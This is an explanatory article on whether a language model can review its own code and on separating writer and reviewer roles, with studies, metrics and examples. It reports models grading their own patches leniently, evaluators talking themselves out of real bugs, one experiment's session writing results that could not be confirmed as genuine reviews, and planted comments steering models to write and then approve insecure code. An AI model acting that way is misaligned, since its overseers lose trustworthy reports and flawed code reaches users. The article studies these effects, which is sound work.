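# Can a language model review its own code, and how far should writer and checker be separated?

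## How language models write, review and test code

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author check a change to a program before it takes effect. Michael Fagan made it a formal procedure at IBM in 1976, with separate roles for designer, coder, tester and moderator, and reported that inspections could in some cases find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Lighter forms followed, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes. Open-source programmers began mailing one another patches, text files that list the lines a change adds and removes. GitHub, launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, a web page where a developer proposes a change and others comment on it before it goes in.

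Language models now write, review and test a good deal of code. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A program carries out the model's commands, feeds the results back to it, and repeats until the task looks complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts agents, which take on whole tasks such as fixing a bug, with older code-completion assistants, which help with single lines or blocks. Agents can also review code. The writer is whoever produces a change, and the reviewer is whoever judges it, whether a model or a person. One model can do both, sometimes within a single conversation, and people disagree about how far a team should separate the two roles.

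### One change from request to merge

*Models should verify each other*, a UT Austin lecture on coding agents, describes a repair to a web service that holds data for many client companies. The service keeps recent results in a cache to reuse them. It files each result under a user number alone, so user 7 at one company can receive the data of user 7 at another. A developer asks an agent to fix the key under which the service files each result.

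A request is part of a session, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, defines as a conversation with its own context window. The context window is the text the model has to work with: the conversation so far, the files it has read, the output of commands, and any standing instructions. A turn is one complete response, from the user's message until the model stops, with any number of tool calls in between. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Late in a long session, a model may therefore be checking its work against a shortened version of the request.

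The agent reads the cache file and writes a patch that adds the company's identifier to the key. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The part that defines the expected result is called the test oracle. Here a test might store entries for user 7 under companies A and B and check that they stay distinct. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) points out that an agent's change can be checked by the project's existing tests and by tests the agent writes alongside the change. If the agent has misread the request, its own tests will probably repeat the mistake, because it bases both the code and the oracle on the same understanding.

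Tests written by other people also miss bugs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, pairs real GitHub issues with tests that people screened for fairness. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, found that a strengthened set of tests rejects 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 agent patches that had passed the original ones. Some of these patches may fail only because the stronger tests require more than the issue did. The rest are plausible but wrong, and catching them is the main job left for a reviewer.

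A developer can have a patch reviewed in several ways. In self-review, the developer asks the agent in the same session whether it missed anything. In new-session review, the developer gives the patch to another session of the same model, without the earlier conversation. Using a subagent, a helper that the original session launches, is close to new-session review because the subagent normally works in its own context window and returns only a summary. A "forked" subagent, however, starts with a copy of the whole conversation. In cross-model review, the developer gives the patch to a different model, usually from another AI developer. The developer can also choose when reviews happen. GitHub's *Use Copilot code review across the pull request lifecycle* describes reviews that run on request, or automatically on drafts, on newly opened pull requests or after every new push.

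A reviewer does not need the power to merge a change, which means adding it to the shared code. According to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, the Copilot reviewer only leaves comments, which do not count toward the approvals a project may require. If Copilot wrote the change and the project requires approvals, the developer who reviews it cannot supply the required approval, and another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The model's verdict has more force in Trust My Bot, the agent software behind the study by Shen and colleagues, which runs a model review as a gate on every push.

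So the model that wrote the draft may act again at almost any later point. It can write the tests for its own code, decide that the work is finished, review the patch and, in some pipelines, decide whether to merge it. This can happen even in systems that assign separate roles. Research systems such as MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) surveys, divide the work among roles such as analyst, coder and tester, but a role can be just a prompt, and one model can fill them all.

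Public GitHub data give a rough idea of how often the same AI product writes and reviews code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. AI tools reviewed 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with a few thousand counted in both groups. Much of this seems to follow from how vendors package their tools. Among AI-reviewed pull requests, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of those it wrote, while Claude Code reviewed 0.5% of its own. These counts don't measure how many reviews were cross-model, because two products may run the same model and one product may run several.

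### Why a reviewer misses an error

If the repaired cache still leaks and the reviewer passes it, the reviewer may lack the ability to find the fault. When the leak appears only if two requests arrive at the same instant, a reviewer that cannot reason through the timing, or cannot run the program to trigger the leak, will miss it no matter who wrote the code. A new session of the same model helps little, since a new context is "not automatically smarter", according to a second UT Austin lecture. A different model helps if it is better at finding this kind of error, but may do harm if it is worse. Tools for running the code help any model that uses them.

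The reviewer may also share the writer's misunderstanding. A model that assumes user numbers are unique across companies will write the faulty key and find nothing wrong with it on review. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that such a review is circular without a statement of intent from outside the code, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. In his constructed example, an agent writes a function that splits a list into pages, along with tests for two pages of a ten-item list, which pass. The function fails when the number of items divides exactly by the page size and the caller works out the last page from the total, but neither the code nor the tests indicate that this case is missing.

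Zietsman's example does little more than illustrate the mechanism, because a Claude model caught all five textbook boundary errors every time in his own trials. The argument is stronger where correct behaviour depends on something a model is unlikely to have learned, such as an internal company policy. Cross-model review helps when the second model does not share the writer's false assumption. A specification, which is a statement of what the code must do, written independently of the code, addresses the problem more directly, though only for the cases somebody thought to specify. For example, if the specification requires that two companies' entries never mix, a test derived from it can catch code that mixes them, whatever either model assumed.

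A model may also be able to detect a fault in code but judge it leniently because it wrote the code itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having models rate the same code in the turn in which they had written it, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the code arrived in a user's message. Ratings tended to be more lenient in the conversation where the model had written the code. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself produce this leniency, so the effect seems to depend on the structure of the conversation.

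A new session removes that cue. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends this approach, with a reviewer that sees the patch and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. A model could still favour code in its own style even with no record of having written it (self-preference), and only a different reviewer would help with that. The wording of the request also matters. UT Austin blames a "helpful tone" for some drift toward approval and tells students to ask for findings instead of praise. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

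The causes are hard to tell apart from outside because each one lets a wrong change pass. To separate them, an experiment has to keep the code fixed and vary the session, the model or the information the reviewer receives.

### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong change and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 wrong patches and 50 correct ones, and rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones. If wrong patches are the target, precision is the share of rejected patches that are wrong (30 of 35), and recall is the share of wrong patches that are rejected (30 of 50). Some studies treat correct code as the target instead, which changes both figures.

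| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance rate | share of wrong patches that pass | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| False alarm rate | share of correct patches that the reviewer rejects | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Precision | share of rejections that hit a wrong patch | 30 of 35, or 86% |
| Recall | share of wrong patches that the reviewer rejects | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.71 |
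| AUROC | chance that a random correct patch gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties counting half | correct patches rated 9 and 6, wrong ones 7 and 2: three of four pairs in the right order, or 0.75 |

F1 needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of patches. If the same reviewer, with the same two error rates, checks a batch of 10 wrong patches and 90 correct ones, it rejects 6 wrong and 9 correct patches. Precision drops to 40%, and F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.48. Shen and colleagues therefore report balanced agreement, the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, which is 0.75 in both batches. A team may care more about the share of passing patches that are correct, which is 69% in the even batch and 95% in the other. The result of a review gate therefore depends heavily on how often the writer's patches are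 correct.

AUROC applies when the reviewer gives a rating instead of a verdict. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every correct patch is rated above every wrong one. In the SWE-bench test by Khullar and colleagues, AUROC was 0.99 when models rated patches in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn of the conversation where they wrote the patch, and 0.89 in the same turn. Adding two points to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged, even though more bad code would pass at a fixed pass mark. The fall in AUROC therefore suggests that leniency raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

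All of these figures depend on correctly labelling which patches are wrong. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels on their 90 patches, they changed 11.

### The errors that two reviewers both miss

Adding a reviewer helps to the extent that it catches what the other one let through. Let two reviewers each miss a share *m* of wrong changes, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

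*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

This follows from scoring each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. That average equals the product of the separate averages, *m*², plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is *r* times the variance of each score, *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.4, a single reviewer lets through 40 of 100 wrong changes. A second reviewer reduces that to 16 if *r* is 0 and to 28 if *r* is 0.5, but catches none of the remaining 40 if *r* is 1. In these three cases, the second reviewer misses 40%, 70% and 100% of what the first let through. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply the same reasoning to an AI auditor and the AI system it audits.

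Raw agreement is a poor guide to the correlation *r*, which measures only the agreement beyond what two systems' detection rates would produce by chance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a study of reviewers of scientific papers, notes that two systems that detect 80% and 91% of a set of errors would agree on about 75% of them by chance.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two reviewers that never communicate can still have correlated misses (*r* > 0), because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of wrong changes and 70% of the harder half, for an average of 40%. Two separate runs both miss 1% of the easier half and 49% of the harder half, for an average of 25%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. That is a correlation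 of about 0.38, even though neither run influenced the other. Misses from two runs of the same procedure are always positively correlated unless every fault is equally hard to find.

Two reviewers that follow different procedures can do better than this, and even better than two whose errors are independent. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the wrong changes that the first finds easy and 10% of the others, only 7 wrong changes in 100 get past both. This is the theoretical case for mixing reviewers, but language models do not seem to complement one another this well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

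A second reviewer can also be more accurate than the first. Suppose the first misses 40% of wrong changes and the second misses 20%, with *r* at 0.5. For unequal reviewers, the formula replaces *m*² with the product of the two miss rates and *m*(1 − *m*) with the product of the two standard deviations. Both reviewers then miss about 18 in 100 wrong changes, which is nearly as good as if the second also missed 40% but its misses were independent of the first's. A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If either reviewer can block a change and each independently raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones, the pair will block 19% of correct changes.

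### Separation of duties

People divided tasks so that no single party could both make and approve a change long before coding agents existed. In accounting, the classic rule assigns three duties to different people: custody of assets, authorization of transactions that affect them, and recording of those transactions. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, the purpose is to keep anyone from being able "both to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud" in their ordinary work.

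David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duty into the theory of computer security in 1987. Military security dealt mostly with keeping secrets, but they argued that commercial firms usually care more about keeping accurate records. They proposed two kinds of protection, which Purdue University teaches as well-formed transactions, modelled on double-entry bookkeeping, and separation of duty. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* defines the separation rule as a ban on one person carrying out certain functions, or sequences of functions, alone. Security standards later extended the rule to software changes. For a coding agent, it would mean that the account that writes a patch has no permission to merge it.

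Such a rule stops a patch from entering the product on the writer's verdict alone, but it does not make anyone better at finding bugs. An approver with separate authority who lacks the skill to spot the leaking cache, or who shares the writer's false assumption, will approve it as readily as the writer would.

That gives four arrangements to compare. A new session can review the code without the context of the session that wrote it. A different model can do the review. Tests can be written from the specification, without sight of the code, so that the standard of correctness doesn't depend on the patch. An approver with separate authority can make the final decision instead of the writer. Teams can combine these, for instance by giving the specification to a new session of a model from another developer and leaving the merge to a person.

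## The view that one model can write and review

The cheapest of these arrangements uses one model to write the patch and then review it, in the same session or a new one. People who favour this usually argue that checking code is easier than writing it, so a model that can write a patch should be able to check one. They add that a second pass costs little and that the model already has the requirements.

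The claim that reviewing code is easier than writing it is appealing because a writer has to get everything right, whereas a reviewer needs only one input on which the code fails. For example, two users numbered 7 at different companies are enough to expose the leaking cache, and thinking of that pair takes less work than designing a cache. A good checker could also improve results a lot. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. In the pooled runs of the public leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks have at least one correct attempt. That figure is a ceiling, because it combines many different systems and assumes a judge that always picks a correct attempt. Ordinary model judges fall short of it, partly because they often give competing attempts the same score (27% of the time on this benchmark).

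Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts the cost of a typical review at about 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process and vendors bill for), compared with more than 50,000 for the session that produced the work. Reviewing in the same session also saves computation, because the system can reuse what it has already done on the conversation. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, although their results count against reviewing in the same session.

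The writer's knowledge of the requirements is harder to measure. Suppose a developer mentions halfway through a session that one old client still sends user numbers without a company identifier, and the agent adds an odd-looking branch to handle it. The agent knows why the branch is there, but a reviewer that has not seen the conversation may flag it as a mistake or recommend deleting it.

### From self-refinement to trained self-verification

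The idea became popular in 2023 with Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and revises it. Self-Debug, from the same year, applied a similar loop to programs. The model explains its own code and, where tests exist, receives the test results before revising it.

In Self-Refine, the feedback comes from the model's own reading of its draft within a single session, whereas a failed test gives the model new information. Song recounts that Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed earlier work the same year and found none that showed successful correction from a model's own feedback alone. Both papers predate today's reasoning models, and a coding agent can usually run its code, so their findings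 are stronger evidence against simply asking a model to "check your work" than against self-review with tools.

Later researchers trained models to check answers instead of only prompting them to. A common way to improve a model's answers is to sample several and let an outside checker pick among them. This checker is a reward model, a separate model trained to score outputs. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that this method brought only marginal gains for models specialised in a kind of reasoning. According to the paper, this was because the general reward model had learned from a different distribution of answers from the one the specialised model produces. The researchers instead trained one model both to answer and to judge its own answers in a single process of reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good outputs adjust the model.

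The most interesting argument for using one model is that a checker that has seen thousands of the writer's answers should recognize their typical errors. But familiarity can make a checker too accepting. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers 37 models, found smaller gains when a model checked its own solutions, or those of a closely related model, than when it checked those of an unrelated one. The gains shrank as the checker's own solutions became more similar to those it was judging, which suggests that models tend to accept answers resembling what they would have written. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern, and the paper advises against using strong reasoning models as their own checkers.

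The two results are compatible. The models in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* were small, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained to judge their own work. A developer who asks an off-the-shelf agent to review its own patch cannot count on the same benefit.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 study, tested the premise by comparing how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they judge proposed solutions to them. Models were often less accurate as judges, across several benchmarks and model families, and in program synthesis, multiple-choice and multi-step problems. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small local errors in otherwise correct solutions. Giving them explicit grading criteria helped.

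This is nearly the reverse of what the argument predicts. If a reviewer needs only one failing input to reject code, wrong code should be easier to judge than correct code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) found the same imbalance when it tested whether 14 models could tell if C programs satisfied stated properties. All of them were right on more than 84% of the programs where the property held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. The strongest models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the programs where the property held and caught 92.0% of the violations, although the latter figure fell to 77.7% for programs of 101 to 200 lines, which are far shorter than the programs many real patches touch.

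One reason may be that models check the answer and pay less attention to the reasoning behind it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, from June 2026, used mathematical solutions that contain a trivial flaw in the reasoning but reach a valid final answer. People were only 6% worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems. Some frontier models scored as low as 48% at grading, although they solved the problems almost perfectly. This may be because, as their written reasoning shows, they often worked out the answer themselves and then looked for a match. A code reviewer with the same habit might see that the tests pass, look no further, and approve a patch that is plausible but wrong.

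These comparisons do not settle whether self-review is worth doing, because accuracy is a poor measure of what a reviewer contributes. In the earlier batch of 10 wrong patches and 90 correct ones, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but catches nothing. The example reviewer is right only 87% of the time, less often than the writer, yet it raises the share of correct patches from 90% in the whole batch to 95% among those it accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* similarly reports that accuracy can mislead, whereas a measure of the improvement from filtering predicts well how a system performs when it keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer. By that measure, checking helps more on logical and mathematical tasks than on factual recall. This is encouraging for code, at least where the error is in the logic and not in a false belief about a library.

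So the premise is wrong as a general rule, but the view doesn't depend on it, because a model can be worse at reviewing than at writing and still remove errors. It is less clear whether a model removes more of its own errors as models improve. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), a model's ability to check solutions generally rises with its ability to solve problems, but the errors of stronger writers are also harder to detect. These two effects work against each other when a model reviews its own code.

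### Same session or new session

Supporters of using one model for both tasks disagree about whether it should review code in the session where it wrote it. Some want to keep the context from writing the code, while others think the earlier conversation does more harm than good. Course slides from UT Austin compare two ways of asking for a review. A developer can ask the agent whether it missed anything in the change it just made, but its earlier choices remain in view and "agreement is the easy continuation". Or the developer can save the patch to a file and start a new session with a review prompt, the file and an instruction to return only actionable findings. Anthropic also warns that Claude's performance degrades as its context window fills, which is another reason to start a new session.

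The best evidence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To study code correctness, they used SWE-bench issues that an older, weaker model had failed to solve, so that the tested models would get a fair number wrong. A model received an issue with the relevant files and wrote one patch. They ran the benchmark's tests to check whether the patch was correct, and a model then rated it on a ten-point scale.

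The model rated the patch in one of the three settings described earlier: the turn in which it wrote the patch, a later turn of the same conversation, or a new context. The new context was the baseline, and nothing in it suggested that the model had written the patch. The patch and the rating scale stayed the same, so a change in the ratings had to come from how the prompt presented the patch.

The AUROC of 0.99 in a new context means that the ratings ranked a wrong patch above a correct one in about 1 of every 100 such pairs. This rose to about 8 in 100 in a later turn (0.92) and 11 in 100 in the same turn (0.89). These figures are for patches that GPT-5 wrote, and Khullar and colleagues do not present them as an average over all ten models. Every model showed some leniency, but not every model showed it on every task.

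In a control that helps explain the drop, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, and AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. The conversational format therefore does little harm by itself. The leniency depends mostly on the reviewer having written the code, so a reviewer tested on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere will look reliable but do worse when it reviews its own work.

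Khullar and colleagues gave models an insecure patch to rate in a new context and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. A developer who moves a patch to a new session therefore need not worry much about mentioning where it came from. The experiment does not show that a disclaimer such as "another model wrote this" would undo the leniency in the original conversation.

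More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, as it rated how harmful code was, and longer reasoning weakened the bias only in some cases. The bias could also affect which code gets approved. In one test, the researchers planted comments in source files that led models to write insecure code, then asked the same models whether to approve it. The models were five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as their own.

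Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They did not study long multi-turn sessions or sessions in which a summary has replaced the early conversation, though developers often ask for a self-review in these conditions. The bias might be stronger after hours of work on one design, or weaker if the summary makes the code look less like the model's own. An AUROC of 0.99 also suggests that the wrong patches in this sample were easy to recognise in a new context. The reviewer's skill may matter more than its leniency when errors are subtler.

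Earlier work by Tsui (2025), which Song summarises, supports the same conclusion. Tsui gave 14 open models identical errors, either as part of their own output or as text from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which means that models failed to correct, in their own output, roughly two thirds of the errors they could correct in outside text.

### Song's experiment and its correction

Song tried to measure the benefit of a new session by counting the errors the model found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in total. One error, for example, made a function that counted business days treat Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted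 errors by location and keywords.

Song (2026), published in March, reported an F1 of 28.6 for new-session review and 24.6 for self-review, and called the difference significant. In October, Song published an audit of that paper's records in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a larger study that also used models from other developers as reviewers. The records of the same-model reviews contained no raw model output, because the session that ran the experiment had transcribed the results into files. For one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song excluded that run because he could not confirm that its reviews were genuine.

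| Review condition | What the reviewer had | F1, March | F1, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New session | the work alone | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Self-review | the work and the whole conversation | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | the work and the original request | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Repeated self-review | the conversation and a first review | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The corrected gap of 1.5 points between new-session review and self-review is not statistically significant, and the individual runs seem to be even weaker evidence of an advantage. New-session review scored 37.2, 25.0 and 23.7 in its three runs, and the two remaining self-review runs scored 25.7 and 28.6, so most of the original advantage came from the run that scored 37.2.

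Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, because the self-reviewer could see the original request, while the new-session reviewer saw only the finished work. When the new-session reviewer received the request too, it scored 23.8, below self-review. But its prompt and role were also slightly different, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the new session from the effect of seeing the request.

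The measurements have flaws that could make the reviews look better or worse than they were. In the first run, 20 of the 30 new-session reviews came out in English, and the matching program compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some good findings. It also counted any correct finding of an unplanted defect as a false alarm, and it could credit a finding that pointed to the right line without identifying the error. The surviving same-model records remain unverified.

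One same-model difference remained significant after the audit. A repeated review in the same session did worse than a review in a new session (adjusted *p* = 0.011). The prompt for the second pass included thanks, a warning that the model might have missed something and a request to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. Song reports that this produced more findings per piece than a single self-review (5.5 against 4.8), but with lower precision. Asking a model to find something new may encourage it to report weaker suspicions. Whatever the reason, asking it to review again in the same conversation looks like a poor use of a second call.

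A new session also seems to make little difference to which errors the model finds. On average, a self-review and a new-session review both caught 59.9% of the planted errors that at least one of them caught. The same measure was 52.2% for two new-session reviews and 61.8% for two self-reviews. Song therefore sees no clear sign that changing the session and withholding the request together led the model to find different errors. In one comparison, two new-session reviews together caught 64 of the 150 planted errors, while the better of the two caught 56 alone.

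Song's experiment therefore adds little to the case for a new session, which rests mainly on the study by Khullar and colleagues. The two studies need not conflict, because Khullar and colleagues asked for a score, whereas Song asked for a list of errors and their locations. A model that scores its own work too generously may be less lenient when it has to search for specific faults. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, it supports the common advice to ask reviewers for findings instead of a verdict.

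### What to pass to the reviewer

Moving the review to a new session requires deciding what the reviewer should receive, a decision that self-review avoids. The reviewer can receive the code, the request, an explanation of the change and the conversation history from the writer's session.

The reviewer has to see the code, and the patch alone is often not enough. If the repaired cache has a second caller that still uses the old key, the fault is in a file the patch doesn't change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of changes to encryption code in the storage system TrueNAS. The review found an older bug in neighbouring code that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every synchronisation. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have had little chance of finding it.

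The reviewer should also get the request, because a neat patch that does the wrong thing may show no sign of the error without it. Song's scores are slight evidence that the request may not help, and his reviewers from other developers did not do consistently better with or without it. But many of his planted errors, such as contradictions or wrong facts, were visible in the work itself. In the baseline of Khullar and colleagues, which had the AUROC of 0.99, the reviewer saw the issue but not the writer's conversation. The benefit of explicit criteria in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also suggests that the request helps.

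The explanation is riskier, because it usually contains a claim that the code is right. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how such claims affect a reviewer. They took 250 vulnerable files from a collection of real security flaws, along with the repaired version of each. Three of the vulnerable files were missing their content, which left 497 files. Six models judged every file under five prompts that set the same task. One prompt was neutral, two suggested that the code had a flaw (one weakly, one strongly), and two suggested that it was secure (again, one weakly and one strongly).

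The strong assurance that the code was secure had the largest effect. The table gives the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, "secure" prompt | Repaired files, neutral prompt | Repaired files, "secure" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
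| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The fall in detection is less alarming in light of the results for repaired files. Under the neutral prompt, most of the models flagged nearly everything, repaired or not, so their high detection rates are weak evidence of an ability to recognise the flaw. The assurance made them flag fewer files of both kinds. Some of the flags on repaired files were fair, since a hand check of 240 of them found that a quarter pointed to a real but unrelated bug.

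Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the right reason when they flagged a vulnerable file. Claude Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of its detections under the neutral prompt and 61.5% under the strong assurance. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates shows that it correctly identified the flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files without the assurance and 55% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 41% and 44%. For these two models, the assurance mostly removed flags raised for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, practically stopped reviewing and correctly identified only 8 of the 247 flaws. The weak assurance barely changed detection for four of the six models, but it cut detection by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

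Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern with eight models and three programming languages. They kept the code fixed and varied the stated author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier analysis. Reassuring and alarming framings changed detections and false alarms by nearly equal amounts, so precision barely changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the actual vulnerability. The effect was generally stronger for flaws that take reasoning to detect than for those with a recognisable surface pattern. Wording had the largest effect on average, followed by an earlier verdict and then the author's reputation. The effect of reputation is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding about stated authorship, because "you wrote this" gives a model rather little information about the code's quality,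 unlike "a principal security engineer wrote this".

Both experiments concern security flaws and assurances that researchers wrote. A writer's own explanation may be more specific and more useful, and it can contain facts the reviewer needs, such as that an old client sends no company identifier. It is sensible to separate those facts from the writer's opinion of its work and pass them on as requirements. A reviewer can check the code against "Requests from this client lack an identifier", but may stop looking if it is told "I handled all the edge cases". An earlier review that passed the code should also be treated as opinion and withheld, at least until the new reviewer has listed its own findings.

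That leaves little reason to pass on the full history. It carries the writer's commitments and fills the context window, and the constraints in it are easier to use once somebody has written them down separately. The strongest remaining argument for self-review is that writing them down takes work, and a separate reviewer won't know about any that are missed.

### A separate reviewer on the same model

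In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications with three agents, all of which initially ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. The agents communicate through files, so the evaluator does not need the generator's conversation in its context.

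The first version worked in sprints, each devoted to one feature. Before coding, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a written contract. One sprint, for the level editor of a video-game maker, had 27 criteria. The generator built the feature and assessed its own work. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would, and tested the server and the database. It scored the sprint on several criteria and sent the work back with detailed comments if any score fell below the minimum for that criterion. The evaluator worked from agreed criteria and a running program instead of the writer's account of it, which is close to what the experiments support.

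Rajasekaran introduced a separate evaluator because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems but would "then talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal", and it tested only superficially. He repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt until its grading seemed reasonable, though it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. He found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

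The evidence for the three-agent system is thin because it comes from a few demonstrations. A single agent given a one-sentence request for a game maker produced a game that did not respond to input. The three-agent system produced a playable game from the same request, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner may account for much of the improvement, because it turned the request into a specification with 16 features, and no run measured the evaluator's contribution separately.

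When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He found the evaluator an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model handled well alone, but it still caught real gaps on harder ones. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not move clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button captured no sound. By his account, a same-model reviewer is worth its cost when a task is near the limit of what the writing model can do alone, and that limit changes with each new model.

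Anthropic's commercial Code Review, launched in the same month, also uses fresh agents from the company that makes the coding agent. Several agents look for bugs in a pull request in parallel, check each suspected bug to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, so a thorough review is no longer the nearly free second pass that the argument started from. Anthropic says that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The tool therefore seems to raise few false alarms, but its false acceptance rate is unknown because nobody counted the bugs it missed. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a pull request to a person.

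## The view that a different model should review

Starting a new session removes the conversation in which a model wrote its code, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. If training left the model with a false belief about a library, or never taught it to look for a certain kind of failure, it will have the same gap when it reviews. A model from another developer learned from partly different data, by different methods, and may have different gaps. People who hold this view therefore want a different model to review the code, usually in a new session as well.

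GitHub, which has built a reviewer that uses a different model, argues that a model checking its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". In *Cross-Model Adversarial Review*, Vaughan (2026) recommends that Claude review code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because Claude was trained differently, not because it is more skilled. By this argument, a second model that is no better than the first could still help if it makes different mistakes.

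Vaughan also argues that a model will excuse the same shortcut at review that it excused while writing, and that better prompting cannot fix this. This argument is weaker because, in the SWE-bench test by Khullar and colleagues, a model could accurately rate its own patch in a new context. The case for using a different model rests mainly on gaps in the first model's knowledge.

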